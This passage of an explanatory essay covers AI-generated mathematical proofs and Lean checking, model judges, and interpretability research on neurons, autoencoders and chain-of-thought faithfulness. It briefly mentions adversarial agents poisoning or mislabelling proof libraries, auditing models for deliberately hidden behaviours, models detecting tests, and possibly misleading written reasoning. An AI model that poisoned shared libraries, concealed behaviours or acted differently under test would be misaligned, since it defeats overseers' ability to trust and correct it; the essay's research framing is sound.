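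Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long. Its Lean version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). OpenAI's Lean version has about 440,000 lines, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Fortnow uses the name "de Bruijn factor" for the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. If a page holds 40 lines, this factor is about 26 for Anthropic's proof.

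Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's version. This establishes that a particular formal theorem follows from its axioms and definitions. Someone who has read the theorem and those definitions can accept the result without reading most of the 73,000 lines. Aaronson considers this a much higher standard than journals normally require.

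### Checked but not understood

*Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts how Fortnow, a new graduate student in 1985, spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. When Fortnow began to present it, the supervisor, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition instead of the details, and Fortnow "had nothing". Fortnow gained that understanding years later, when writing a different proof of the same result with Sophie Laplante.

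Lean has made this situation far more common. Anthropic stated in its repository on release that no human mathematician had checked the proof of VP ≠ VNP. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from the same month has about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker on it and announced "full confidence" the next day.

AlphaProof's network couldn't explain its choice of lemmas, and even the finished proofs explain little. A Lean proof leaves out no logical step, but a reader may still have no idea why anyone would try a particular construction. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) compares this problem to understanding software. A Lean proof is a kind of program, and people can use a program for years without knowing how it works.

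The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows that a checked proof can still take a lot of work to understand. The conjecture concerns equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Under the conjecture, finding an assignment that satisfies just 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even if some assignment satisfies 99% of them. OpenAI released a proof in October 2026, with a Lean version. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem since about 2009, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra about the purpose of one part of the construction, the model had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer.

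Moshkovitz then spent weeks on the proof with Håstad, Subhash Khot (who had posed the conjecture), and others. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, this led to a two-hour talk that gave specialists a "mental map". The map identifies the main new idea, a way of encoding information that Moshkovitz calls "Hadamard with a noise test", and ingredients that could be useful elsewhere, such as a trick for bounding a probability. The talk did not make the theorem more certain, but it allowed other people to build on the proof.

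The laboratories have handled this work differently. OpenAI published its October results without waiting for anyone to explain them, which set off a race to do so. Anthropic gave Virginia Williams and Josh Alman the key idea for faster algorithms for two well-known problems, and paid them to write a readable account before the announcement. Aaronson sees drawbacks in both approaches. People may get little credit for explaining a messy proof under the first, while the second lets a company choose which mathematicians get to do the explaining.

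Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a readable version themselves. Their paper, posted on the same day as the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, is about the cheapest way to connect every point in a network. If cables between four towns cost 1 for A–B, 2 for B–C, 3 for A–C and 4 for C–D, the cheapest way to connect the towns leaves out A–C and costs 7. The new algorithm finds the cheapest connections in time proportional to the size of the network, without using random numbers. The best earlier method that didn't use random numbers was slower by a factor that grows with the network but stays below 5 for any realistic one.

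They write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra. Aaronson quotes them as saying that they first verified the argument carefully, then simplified and clarified it. They did this checking by hand, whereas Lean did it for VP ≠ VNP, and they produced an argument that other specialists can follow. Hand-checking was manageable for three people working on one algorithm, but it wouldn't be for 17 million lines.

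### Whether the theorem says what people meant

Lean also accepts this:

```
theorem goldbach (n : Nat) : ∃ p q : Nat, p + q = n := ⟨0, n, Nat.zero_add n⟩
```

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The Lean theorem is named after the conjecture, but it states only that every number n is the sum of two numbers, which the proof shows using 0 and n. Lean correctly accepts the proof. Wentworth's point about labels applies because Lean's kernel doesn't use the theorem's name.

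That mistake would soon be noticed, but smaller ones are harder to see. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0, and a formula with a minus sign may not mean what it means in a textbook. The definition of a circuit could also be wrong. Calculating x⁸ takes three multiplications if the circuit can reuse x² and x⁴, and seven if it can't. If someone forgot to allow reuse, the theorem about the permanent would become a weaker one about formulas, and Lean would still accept it. Anthropic's repository includes a warning that Lean doesn't show whether the formal statements match the paper. In this case, two companies wrote formal versions of the same conjecture, which gives some extra reassurance. If they worked independently, a mistake in the definitions would have to occur in both versions.

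Claims about P versus NP show why people have to read a formal proof's axioms and theorem statement. The package *p_ne_np* in Reservoir, Lean's public index, is presented as a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP, with no `sorry` and two axioms. *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP via the Pedigree Polytope* (Arthanari, 2026) claims the opposite. At least one must have a gap that Lean doesn't check, such as an added axiom or the step from the formal theorem to the title. Fortnow still described the problem as open on 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Another Reservoir package, *P vs NP* (2026), is presented more carefully, as a theorem that depends on an unproved premise.

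Reservoir also lists a project in which, according to its rules, even an adversarial AI agent can't poison the library, because the kernel rechecks every contribution. This is a good defence against false proofs if the kernel has no bug that an agent could exploit, but it doesn't prevent an agent from adding a true theorem with a misleading name.

A checked proof can still depend on things the checker did not verify. The startup Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), a human reader must still confirm that the Lean statement in the startup's repository matches the published conjecture. One theorem in the repository also relies on another group's result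 that nobody had formalised. Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, considers the proof correct but does not fully understand it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

The translation is easiest to trust when people agree on the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof. The Lean project's leaderboard works this way. It publishes theorems with `sorry` in place of proofs, and outside provers try to fill them in. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote the one-line goal and Claude agents wrote the rest, about 13 million lines. Mistakes in the intermediate statements could waste the agents' time, but they couldn't make the final theorem false, because the kernel checks that the full proof establishes the goal. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a separate program also compared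 the goal with the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

Everyday claims are much harder to put into formal language than Fermat's equation. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, survey formal methods for fact-checking. They count something as a formal guarantee only if a second, independent tool could check it. A chain of Prolog rules passes this test, and a map of where a network's attention went does not. They sort the techniques into five families:

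- Proof-producing techniques yield a derivation, such as a Lean proof.
- Witness-producing techniques yield a case that settles the question, such as a counterexample.
- Certificate-producing techniques yield a certified bound, such as a guarantee of robustness.
- Quantitative techniques yield numbers, such as the probability of a failure.
- Observational techniques yield a monitor's verdict on a system while it runs.

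All five need a precise claim to start with. Kekatos and colleagues classified 121 works and found no formal specification among them of how to put a public claim into checkable form. Existing tools can replace "he" with a name, but they don't determine which population, period or measure the claim is about. Suppose a city recorded 100 burglaries in 2023, 80 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. "Burglary is rising" is true if the comparison starts in 2024 and false if it starts in 2023. A proof checker could verify either result, but not which starting year the speaker meant.

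Without a specification, it is also hard to measure how often translations go wrong. People can catch some errors by trying to prove in Lean that two translations of a sentence are equivalent. But if both translators misread the sentence in the same way, their translations will still pass this check, so someone has to compare them with the original.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge an informal proof or its own answer. This works for any text and avoids the translation into Lean, but the verdict is itself the output of a neural network, with no small kernel that a person could inspect. Asking the same model again is a weaker check than running a second kernel written in another language, because the model may well repeat its mistake.

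Even a fairly accurate judge can accept many wrong proofs. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly 10% of them. Suppose a judge had to pick out 400 correct proofs from 4,000, and accepted 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. It would accept 380 correct proofs and 180 wrong ones, so almost a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. A second judge whose errors were independent of the first's would cut the 180 to 9, but would also reject 19 of the 380 correct proofs. If the second judge accepted the same wrong proofs as the first, all 180 would remain.

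OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that only some had Lean versions. A sign error soon forced the retraction of a partial result on the Hodge Conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Lean would have caught a wrong sign in a step of the proof, but not necessarily one in the statement being proved. One retraction is not enough to estimate the error rate, especially since hardly anyone had understood the papers yet.

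Kekatos and colleagues describe a similar weakness in automated fact-checkers, which usually return a label such as "true" or "false", sometimes with an explanation. The output doesn't record which document was decisive or what would have changed the answer, so confident mistakes look the same as correct answers. Planted evidence can also mislead these systems. A sceptic can check a Lean file by running it, but mostly has to decide whether to trust a written verdict.

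Model judges are still useful where no formal check exists. In the Fermat project, Claude agents reviewed one another's formal statements, a job the kernel can't do. Moshkovitz and Fortnow both describe using AI to work through difficult papers. A specialist can then check the model's suggestion against the text, which is much safer than relying on the model's judgment that the whole proof is right.

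### Outputs and behaviour that no proof covers

Most requests to a language model, like pedestrian detection, have no formal specification, so Lean can check at most some parts of the answer. For example, it could verify that the dose in a patient's medication plan stays under a stated maximum, but not that the plan suits the patient.

A proof checker also verifies only the proof. AI models did part of the work on the Aaronson–Ambainis paper, and no machine checked its prose, so the explanation around a valid theorem could still be wrong. Lean also doesn't check what an agent did while searching for the proof, such as which files it opened.

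A long record of valid proofs is also weak evidence of the model's reliability. The checker rejects invalid proofs, so a model that fails nine times out of ten can still build up a long list of valid ones. When the same model answers a question about a tax return, nothing filters out its wrong answers.

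## Whether symbolic structure can be recovered from weights

When nothing filters out a model's wrong answers, people would like to look inside the model to see how it reaches them. Their ability to do so depends on what training leaves in the weights. If the weights contain structure that researchers can find and read, the medium makes explanation laborious but not impossible.

### Storing a sequence in a matrix

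The simplest way to represent a sentence with vectors is to give each word a vector and add the vectors. But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same total. Smolensky's tensor product representations preserve order by combining each word (the filler) with its position (the role) before adding.

Take two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and two positions, first = (1, 0) and second = (0, 1). The tensor product of a symbol and a position is a matrix with a row for each number in the symbol and a column for each number in the position. Each entry is the product of its row's number and its column's number. "A in first position" therefore has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and "B in second position" has its 1 in the bottom right. Adding these two matrices gives AB, and the opposite pairing gives BA:

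```
AB = | 1  0 |        BA = | 0  1 |
     | 0  1 |             | 1  0 |
```

Multiplying the matrix by the vector for the first position shows which symbol comes first. For AB, the top row gives 1×1 + 0×0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0×1 + 1×0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), which is A. For BA, the same multiplication gives (0, 1), which is B.

These matrices are easy to read only because the vectors are so tidy. Suppose the position vectors were (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) instead. Then AB would be

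```
AB = | 0.6   0.8 |
     | 0.8  −0.6 |
```

and nothing about these four numbers suggests a pair of letters. But multiplying by (0.6, 0.8) still gives (1, 0), because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A network can do this easily, since its layers multiply by fixed numbers anyway. A person has to find the position vectors first.

### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

McCoy and three colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks learn this scheme without anyone building it in. They began with networks that reverse lists of letters, such as Q M Z. In each network, an encoder turns the list into a single vector, and a decoder produces the reversed list from that vector. All ten copies they trained reversed every test list correctly.

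They then trained another model to imitate the encoder, but forced its vectors to have the form

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a letter, rᵢ is the vector for its position, ⊗ is the tensor product, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the sum. Training adjusted fᵢ, rᵢ, W and b to bring the imitation as close as possible to the original vectors. Finally, the researchers gave the imitation vectors to the original decoder. If the decoder still reverses the list, the equation has captured the information needed to do so.

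The swap barely changed the behaviour of three types of network trained on lists, including recurrent networks and transformers. The team found similar structure in seven language models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b, and studied GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, in the most detail.

A close fit could be a coincidence, so the team also edited the vectors. In a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's. The model then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In another test, they fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the equation still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This would be surprising if the model had a separate code for every combination of word and position. The networks therefore seem to have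 the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn said a mind needs.

The equation replaces only the process that produces the vectors. It can show that a vector holds Q first, M second and Z third, but not how the decoder reads them out backwards. Researchers also have to propose the roles before they can fit the equation. They can do this in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, where people have long agreed on most of the roles, but nobody has listed the roles and fillers that make an apology sound reluctant. The result is strongest in fully systematic domains, where symbolic programs already worked best, and is weak evidence about the tacit skills that Cheng considers most valuable.

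*LLMs as a Synthesis between Symbolic and Distributed Approaches to Language* (2025), by the linguist Gemma Boleda, argues that the architecture of language models allows both near-discrete and continuous codes, and that trained models use both. A discrete code suits a yes-or-no property, such as whether a noun is plural, while a continuous code suits one that comes in degrees, such as the warmth of a letter. Boleda reviews evidence that models encode much of grammar almost discretely. If Boleda is right, people could read some of a model's knowledge almost as they read rules, but would need measurements and approximations for the rest.

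### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Tensor products spread each symbol over many numbers. Many neurons in neural networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things that seem unrelated. Anthropic (2023) found one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Early interpretability researchers had hoped to find that each neuron stood for one thing, which would have been simpler.

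The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping codes. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts. One way to do this is to arrange the concepts at equal angles around a circle:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
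| dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| violin | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Monday | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| rain | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by the concept's number for that neuron in the table and adds the results. When only "dog" is present, the score for "dog" is 1, the scores for "apple" and "rain" are 0.31, and the others are negative, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out the right concept. But if "dog" and "violin" are both present, each scores only 0.19 while "apple" scores 0.62, so the network misses both and detects an apple that isn't there.

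Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are present at once. Real networks have far more room because they have thousands of dimensions instead of two. The table also shows why superposition makes neurons hard for people to interpret. Neuron 1 is positive for dogs, apples and rain, which have nothing in common that would explain this.

Superposition is only one explanation for observed polysemanticity, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three others. One is that a network may have no more concepts than neurons but represent them along directions that don't match individual neurons. The toy network that stored "x loves y" as x + y and x − y did this. Both of its units responded to both people, even though it had enough units to give each person a separate one.

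Researchers who accepted superposition stopped studying neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. For the table above, a good dictionary would contain a direction for each of the five concepts. Training rewards the autoencoder only for rebuilding vectors accurately from few entries, so people or models have to work out afterwards what each direction means.

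The method disappointed many researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different dictionaries from the same model. A direction labelled "God" might also respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Lie detectors built from these directions generally did no better than simpler methods.

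Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how language models produce particular outputs and found that explanations based on neurons were as sparse as those based on sparse autoencoders. This was an early sign that such explanations don't require sparse autoencoders.

### Cammarata's challenge

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped produce that evidence. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

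In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now calls the neuron that responds to both cats and cars a V-shape neuron. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate it, and that round shapes inhibit it. A revision of the essay two weeks later clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

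In this view, many neurons that look like arbitrary mixtures developed from a single meaning, through a process Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might conclude that it detects two unrelated things.

The best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer originally had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but used later improvements in network design, and 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest versions had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several, but they did not mix unrelated concepts the most. This suggests that a shortage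 of neurons is not what forces networks to mix them.

For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of poles have one main function and 7% have two related functions, while 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The share of whole neurons with a single function could be lower, because a neuron's two poles may have unrelated functions.

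These percentages depend on what counts as one job. The essay's Titanic neuron also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. A strict judge could call that three jobs, while a lenient one could call it the single job of responding to the age of ocean liners. Cammarata acknowledges this but says the exact score matters less than why things share a neuron.

### Measuring what neurons do

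Cammarata's colleagues followed with experiments that depend less on such judgements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore depended mostly on the strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

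They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was 95% accurate at telling such passages from random text.
- A model used the description to simulate strong activations token by token. This recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.
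- A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison because the description "Colorado" would separate passages about Colorado from nearly everything else without showing whether the neuron also fires for Utah. The simulation is a better test because it uses the description inside the model. Tigges and colleagues also found exceptions, such as a Colorado neuron that is rarely used for tornadoes as well, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

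In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers on Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron in a transformer adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the model's running state, whatever input activates it. The researchers interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

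One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning if it is moved to most other layers.

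This improves on looking only at inputs, but it makes the standard easier to meet in one respect, because a description such as "adds the word John" can be correct when it states only an effect. A person who wants to know what the model has recognised still has to find out whether "John" refers to an apostle or a password, and that information is in other neurons.

The J-lens may also miss a lot. In a comment to one of the tool's developers, Pranav Viswanath quotes their estimate that it accounts for less than a tenth of the activity in Claude's internal processing. If the same is true of the open models, a neuron could have effects that the tool does not show.

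Neurons are still useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to change models' behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped auditors find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model.

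### Replies to the claim that networks are clean

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Much of the excitement came from comparing that number with the essay's figure of 90%. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable, since the older one is for GPT-2 XL and uses a different measure.

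Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools. Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, with a sampling error of only about four percentage points either way. The model hasn't changed since 2023, so the rise must come from better tools, looser standards or both.

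Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, suspects the standards are too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda, who called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Potts, who had earlier argued that networks should be easier to study than living things, said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch.

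Nanda's other objection is that even if every neuron had one clear meaning, knowing those meanings wouldn't be enough to show what the neurons do in combination. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

The number of neurons to read also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs more of them per token than the smallest does.

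| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This shows that explaining a single token could involve hundreds of thousands of clean parts, which is consistent with Cammarata's claim about what each neuron means. Cammarata thinks size may even help, because larger models have narrower neurons and each one researchers understand constrains the interpretation of its neighbours, as in a crossword. He calls it highly speculative to hope that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

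### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder skips the parts and describes a whole activation vector in English. Anthropic introduced the method in 2026, and Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld explain it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. It uses two adapted copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in the place where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short descriptive fragments.
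2. The reconstructor reads only that description and produces a vector.
3. Training adjusts both copies to bring the new vector as close as possible to the original.

This goal doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, Anthropic's researchers first trained both copies on summaries Claude had written of the text before each activation. A penalty then kept the verbalizer's writing close to that style.

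They measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean vector)

For example, if the mean is (0, 0) and the true vector is (3, 4), guessing the mean gives a squared error of 9 + 16 = 25. A reconstruction of (2, 2) has a squared error of 1 + 4 = 5, so the score is 1 − 5/25 = 0.8. For three Claude models, the scores were about 0.6 to 0.8. Each autoencoder covered a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

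When Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description mentioned a plan to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in the wrong language. The descriptions showed it treating an English-speaking user as Russian, though nothing in the prompt suggested this. This led researchers to training data in which somebody had translated the prompts but not the responses.

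The method also picks up information that a model doesn't report. Viswanath injected into Llama-70B only the part of a concept's vector that the J-lens doesn't cover. The model never named the concept when asked, but Anthropic's autoencoder named it almost every time. Smaller models may be harder to read this way. Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability tools, hosts an autoencoder for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The autoencoder works for simple concepts, but Neuronpedia's team couldn't reproduce the result about planning a poem.

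### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without being true of it. Suppose a model has one state for angry users and another for joking users. If the verbalizer always writes "the user mentions the weather" for the angry state and "the user mentions food" for the joking one, the reconstructor can learn which vector goes with which sentence. The score would be perfect even though both descriptions were false. The penalty would not prevent this, because it only keeps the sentences fluent.

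The "rabbit" experiment is good evidence against the most extreme version of this worry. If the words were arbitrary labels, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" would be unlikely to make the model write about a mouse. The descriptions must carry at least some of their ordinary meaning. But the experiment tested only one word in one description, so it doesn't show that the other descriptions are reliable.

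Šekrst and Geld's objection is stronger for claims about what kind of state the model is in. In one test, Anthropic's researchers edited a description so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded". The model's behavior changed, and they took this as evidence that the description had revealed the model's belief. But the edit might work much as a sentence in the prompt would. The state could be a belief, a record of the instructions, or a tendency to give certain answers, and any of these would respond to the edit in the same way.

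The same problem affects claims that a model knows when someone is testing it. The descriptions mention testing more often when prompts look artificial and less often when researchers make them realistic. Some state therefore tracks the difference, but it might represent only the formatting typical of a test.

For comparison, Šekrst and Geld describe an earlier experiment in which Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced a component that seemed to represent Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The swap tested the label "Texas", because the answer could have failed to change as expected. Such checks take a lot of work for every prompt, which is why an automatic method is attractive. Anthropic looks for themes in the descriptions and confirms important findings by other methods.

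### What a full account would contain

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes what would settle such questions. People explain one another mostly by propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or doubting that something is the case. Chalmers argues that interpretability should aim for the same kind of explanation, and proposes the challenge of "thought logging", which means recording all the relevant attitudes of an AI system over time. One entry might be that the system is 90% confident that the user is a doctor, and another that it wants to finish the task quickly.

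A log of this kind needs both a content and an attitude toward it, such as belief. A neuron that responds to V shapes supplies a concept, which is only part of a content. Tensor products can supply a whole content, since they distinguish "the doctor helps the lawyer" from "the lawyer helps the doctor", but they don't show whether the model believes that content or has only read it. Natural language autoencoders produce sentences that mention beliefs and plans, but their training checks those words the least.

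Some philosophers doubt that a network contains anything such a log could list. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued this in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They trained a small network to judge whether sentences such as "dogs have fur" were true. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more, and its weights differed from the first network's throughout. No part of the network stored the extra sentence, so they argued that it makes no sense to ask which stored belief caused a particular answer.

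Suppose ten neurons each add 0.3 to the score for "Paris", and the model gives that answer whenever the score is above 2. Switching off any one neuron lowers the score from 3 to 2.7, so no single neuron is necessary. None is sufficient either, because each adds only 0.3. The knowledge is spread across the group. If the same ten neurons also contributed to hundreds of other facts, there would be no way to remove the one about Paris without affecting the others.

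Shone and Dunlap's results only partly support the objection. They found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, so facts are spread out. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be distributed and still be readable, at least for facts simple enough to have an obvious list of related concepts. The objection is also about what the weights store, and the activations produced while a model answers a particular question might contain a separable state about Paris even if no separable group of weights does. A model's caution and its sense of what a user really wants are harder cases, because nobody knows which neurons should count as related.

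### How much of a large model these methods explain

The high percentages in this research measure small parts of the problem. The 90% figure is the share of poles that seem to have one main function, not the share of a model's behaviour that anyone can predict. An autoencoder's score of 0.8 is for vectors in one layer and doesn't show how the model computed them. Goodfire's simulations made up for 73% of the damage from losing a neuron, but only for strong activations and with the rest of the network intact. If simulations replaced every neuron at once, the errors in each layer would feed into the next.

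Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models is understood, according to Newsroom America. Understanding has no agreed unit, so this is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it comes from someone whose field would benefit from a larger number. Chris Olah of Anthropic, Cammarata's co-author on the 2020 paper about the cat and car neuron, has warned that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

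Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems where it could measure progress, as Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata's essay argues for returning to the larger goal. So far, though, only the tiny networks that add numbers, pick the largest or combine rearrangements have been explained completely enough to support a useful proof.

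## Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

The tokens a language model writes are ordinary words, so people can read them without probes or autoencoders. When models began to write out their reasoning before answering, users seemed to once again have a record of the steps that anyone could follow, as MYCIN's users had.

Written steps can cause an answer, as when someone adding a long column of figures writes down the digits to carry and then uses them. They can also report on an answer, as when a manager writes a memo to explain a decision. The carried digits don't describe anyone's thinking, and the memo may be false even if the decision was sound. A chain of thought can be a cause, a report, both or neither, and evidence that it is one doesn't show that it is the other.

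### Following a path

Suppose a prompt gives six links and asks where the path from R ends:

K→D, B→M, R→K, M→T, F→B, D→P

The path goes from R to K to D to P. The other three links form a second path that is irrelevant to the question. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies this task for paths of any length.

A single-layer transformer can solve the problem if it is allowed to write the intermediate letters. Starting from R, attention finds the link that begins with R, and the model writes the other end, K. K is now the latest token, so repeating the operation gives D and then P. The intermediate letters clearly help cause the answer, because if someone changed K to B, the model would continue to M and T and get the wrong answer.

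Without writing, the model has to reach the end of the path within its fixed number of layers. It can follow more than one link per layer. If one layer works out where each letter leads in two links, the next can combine those results to cover four, and ten layers could in principle cover 1,024. But for any number of layers, some paths are too long. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove this assuming a widely believed conjecture about circuits. Letting the model write a fixed number of steps doesn't remove the limit.

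They also ask whether training that rewards only the final answer would find the step-by-step method. Other methods score well too, including one that wanders back and forth along the path until it reaches the end. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer learns the direct, step-by-step method if enough training examples start near the end of a path. This is encouraging for people who want to read a model's reasoning, because the model learned to write readable steps without being rewarded for them. But the model in the proof could write only the names of points on the paths, so it had no opportunity to write anything misleading.

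### Computing power with and without written steps

The conjecture concerns TC⁰, a class of problems that shallow circuits can solve. These circuits have gates for "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1, like the neuron for 21 features. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input's length, but the number of layers must stay fixed.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰, if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. Like the circuits that define TC⁰, a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a few layers of gates can do the arithmetic of each transformer layer.

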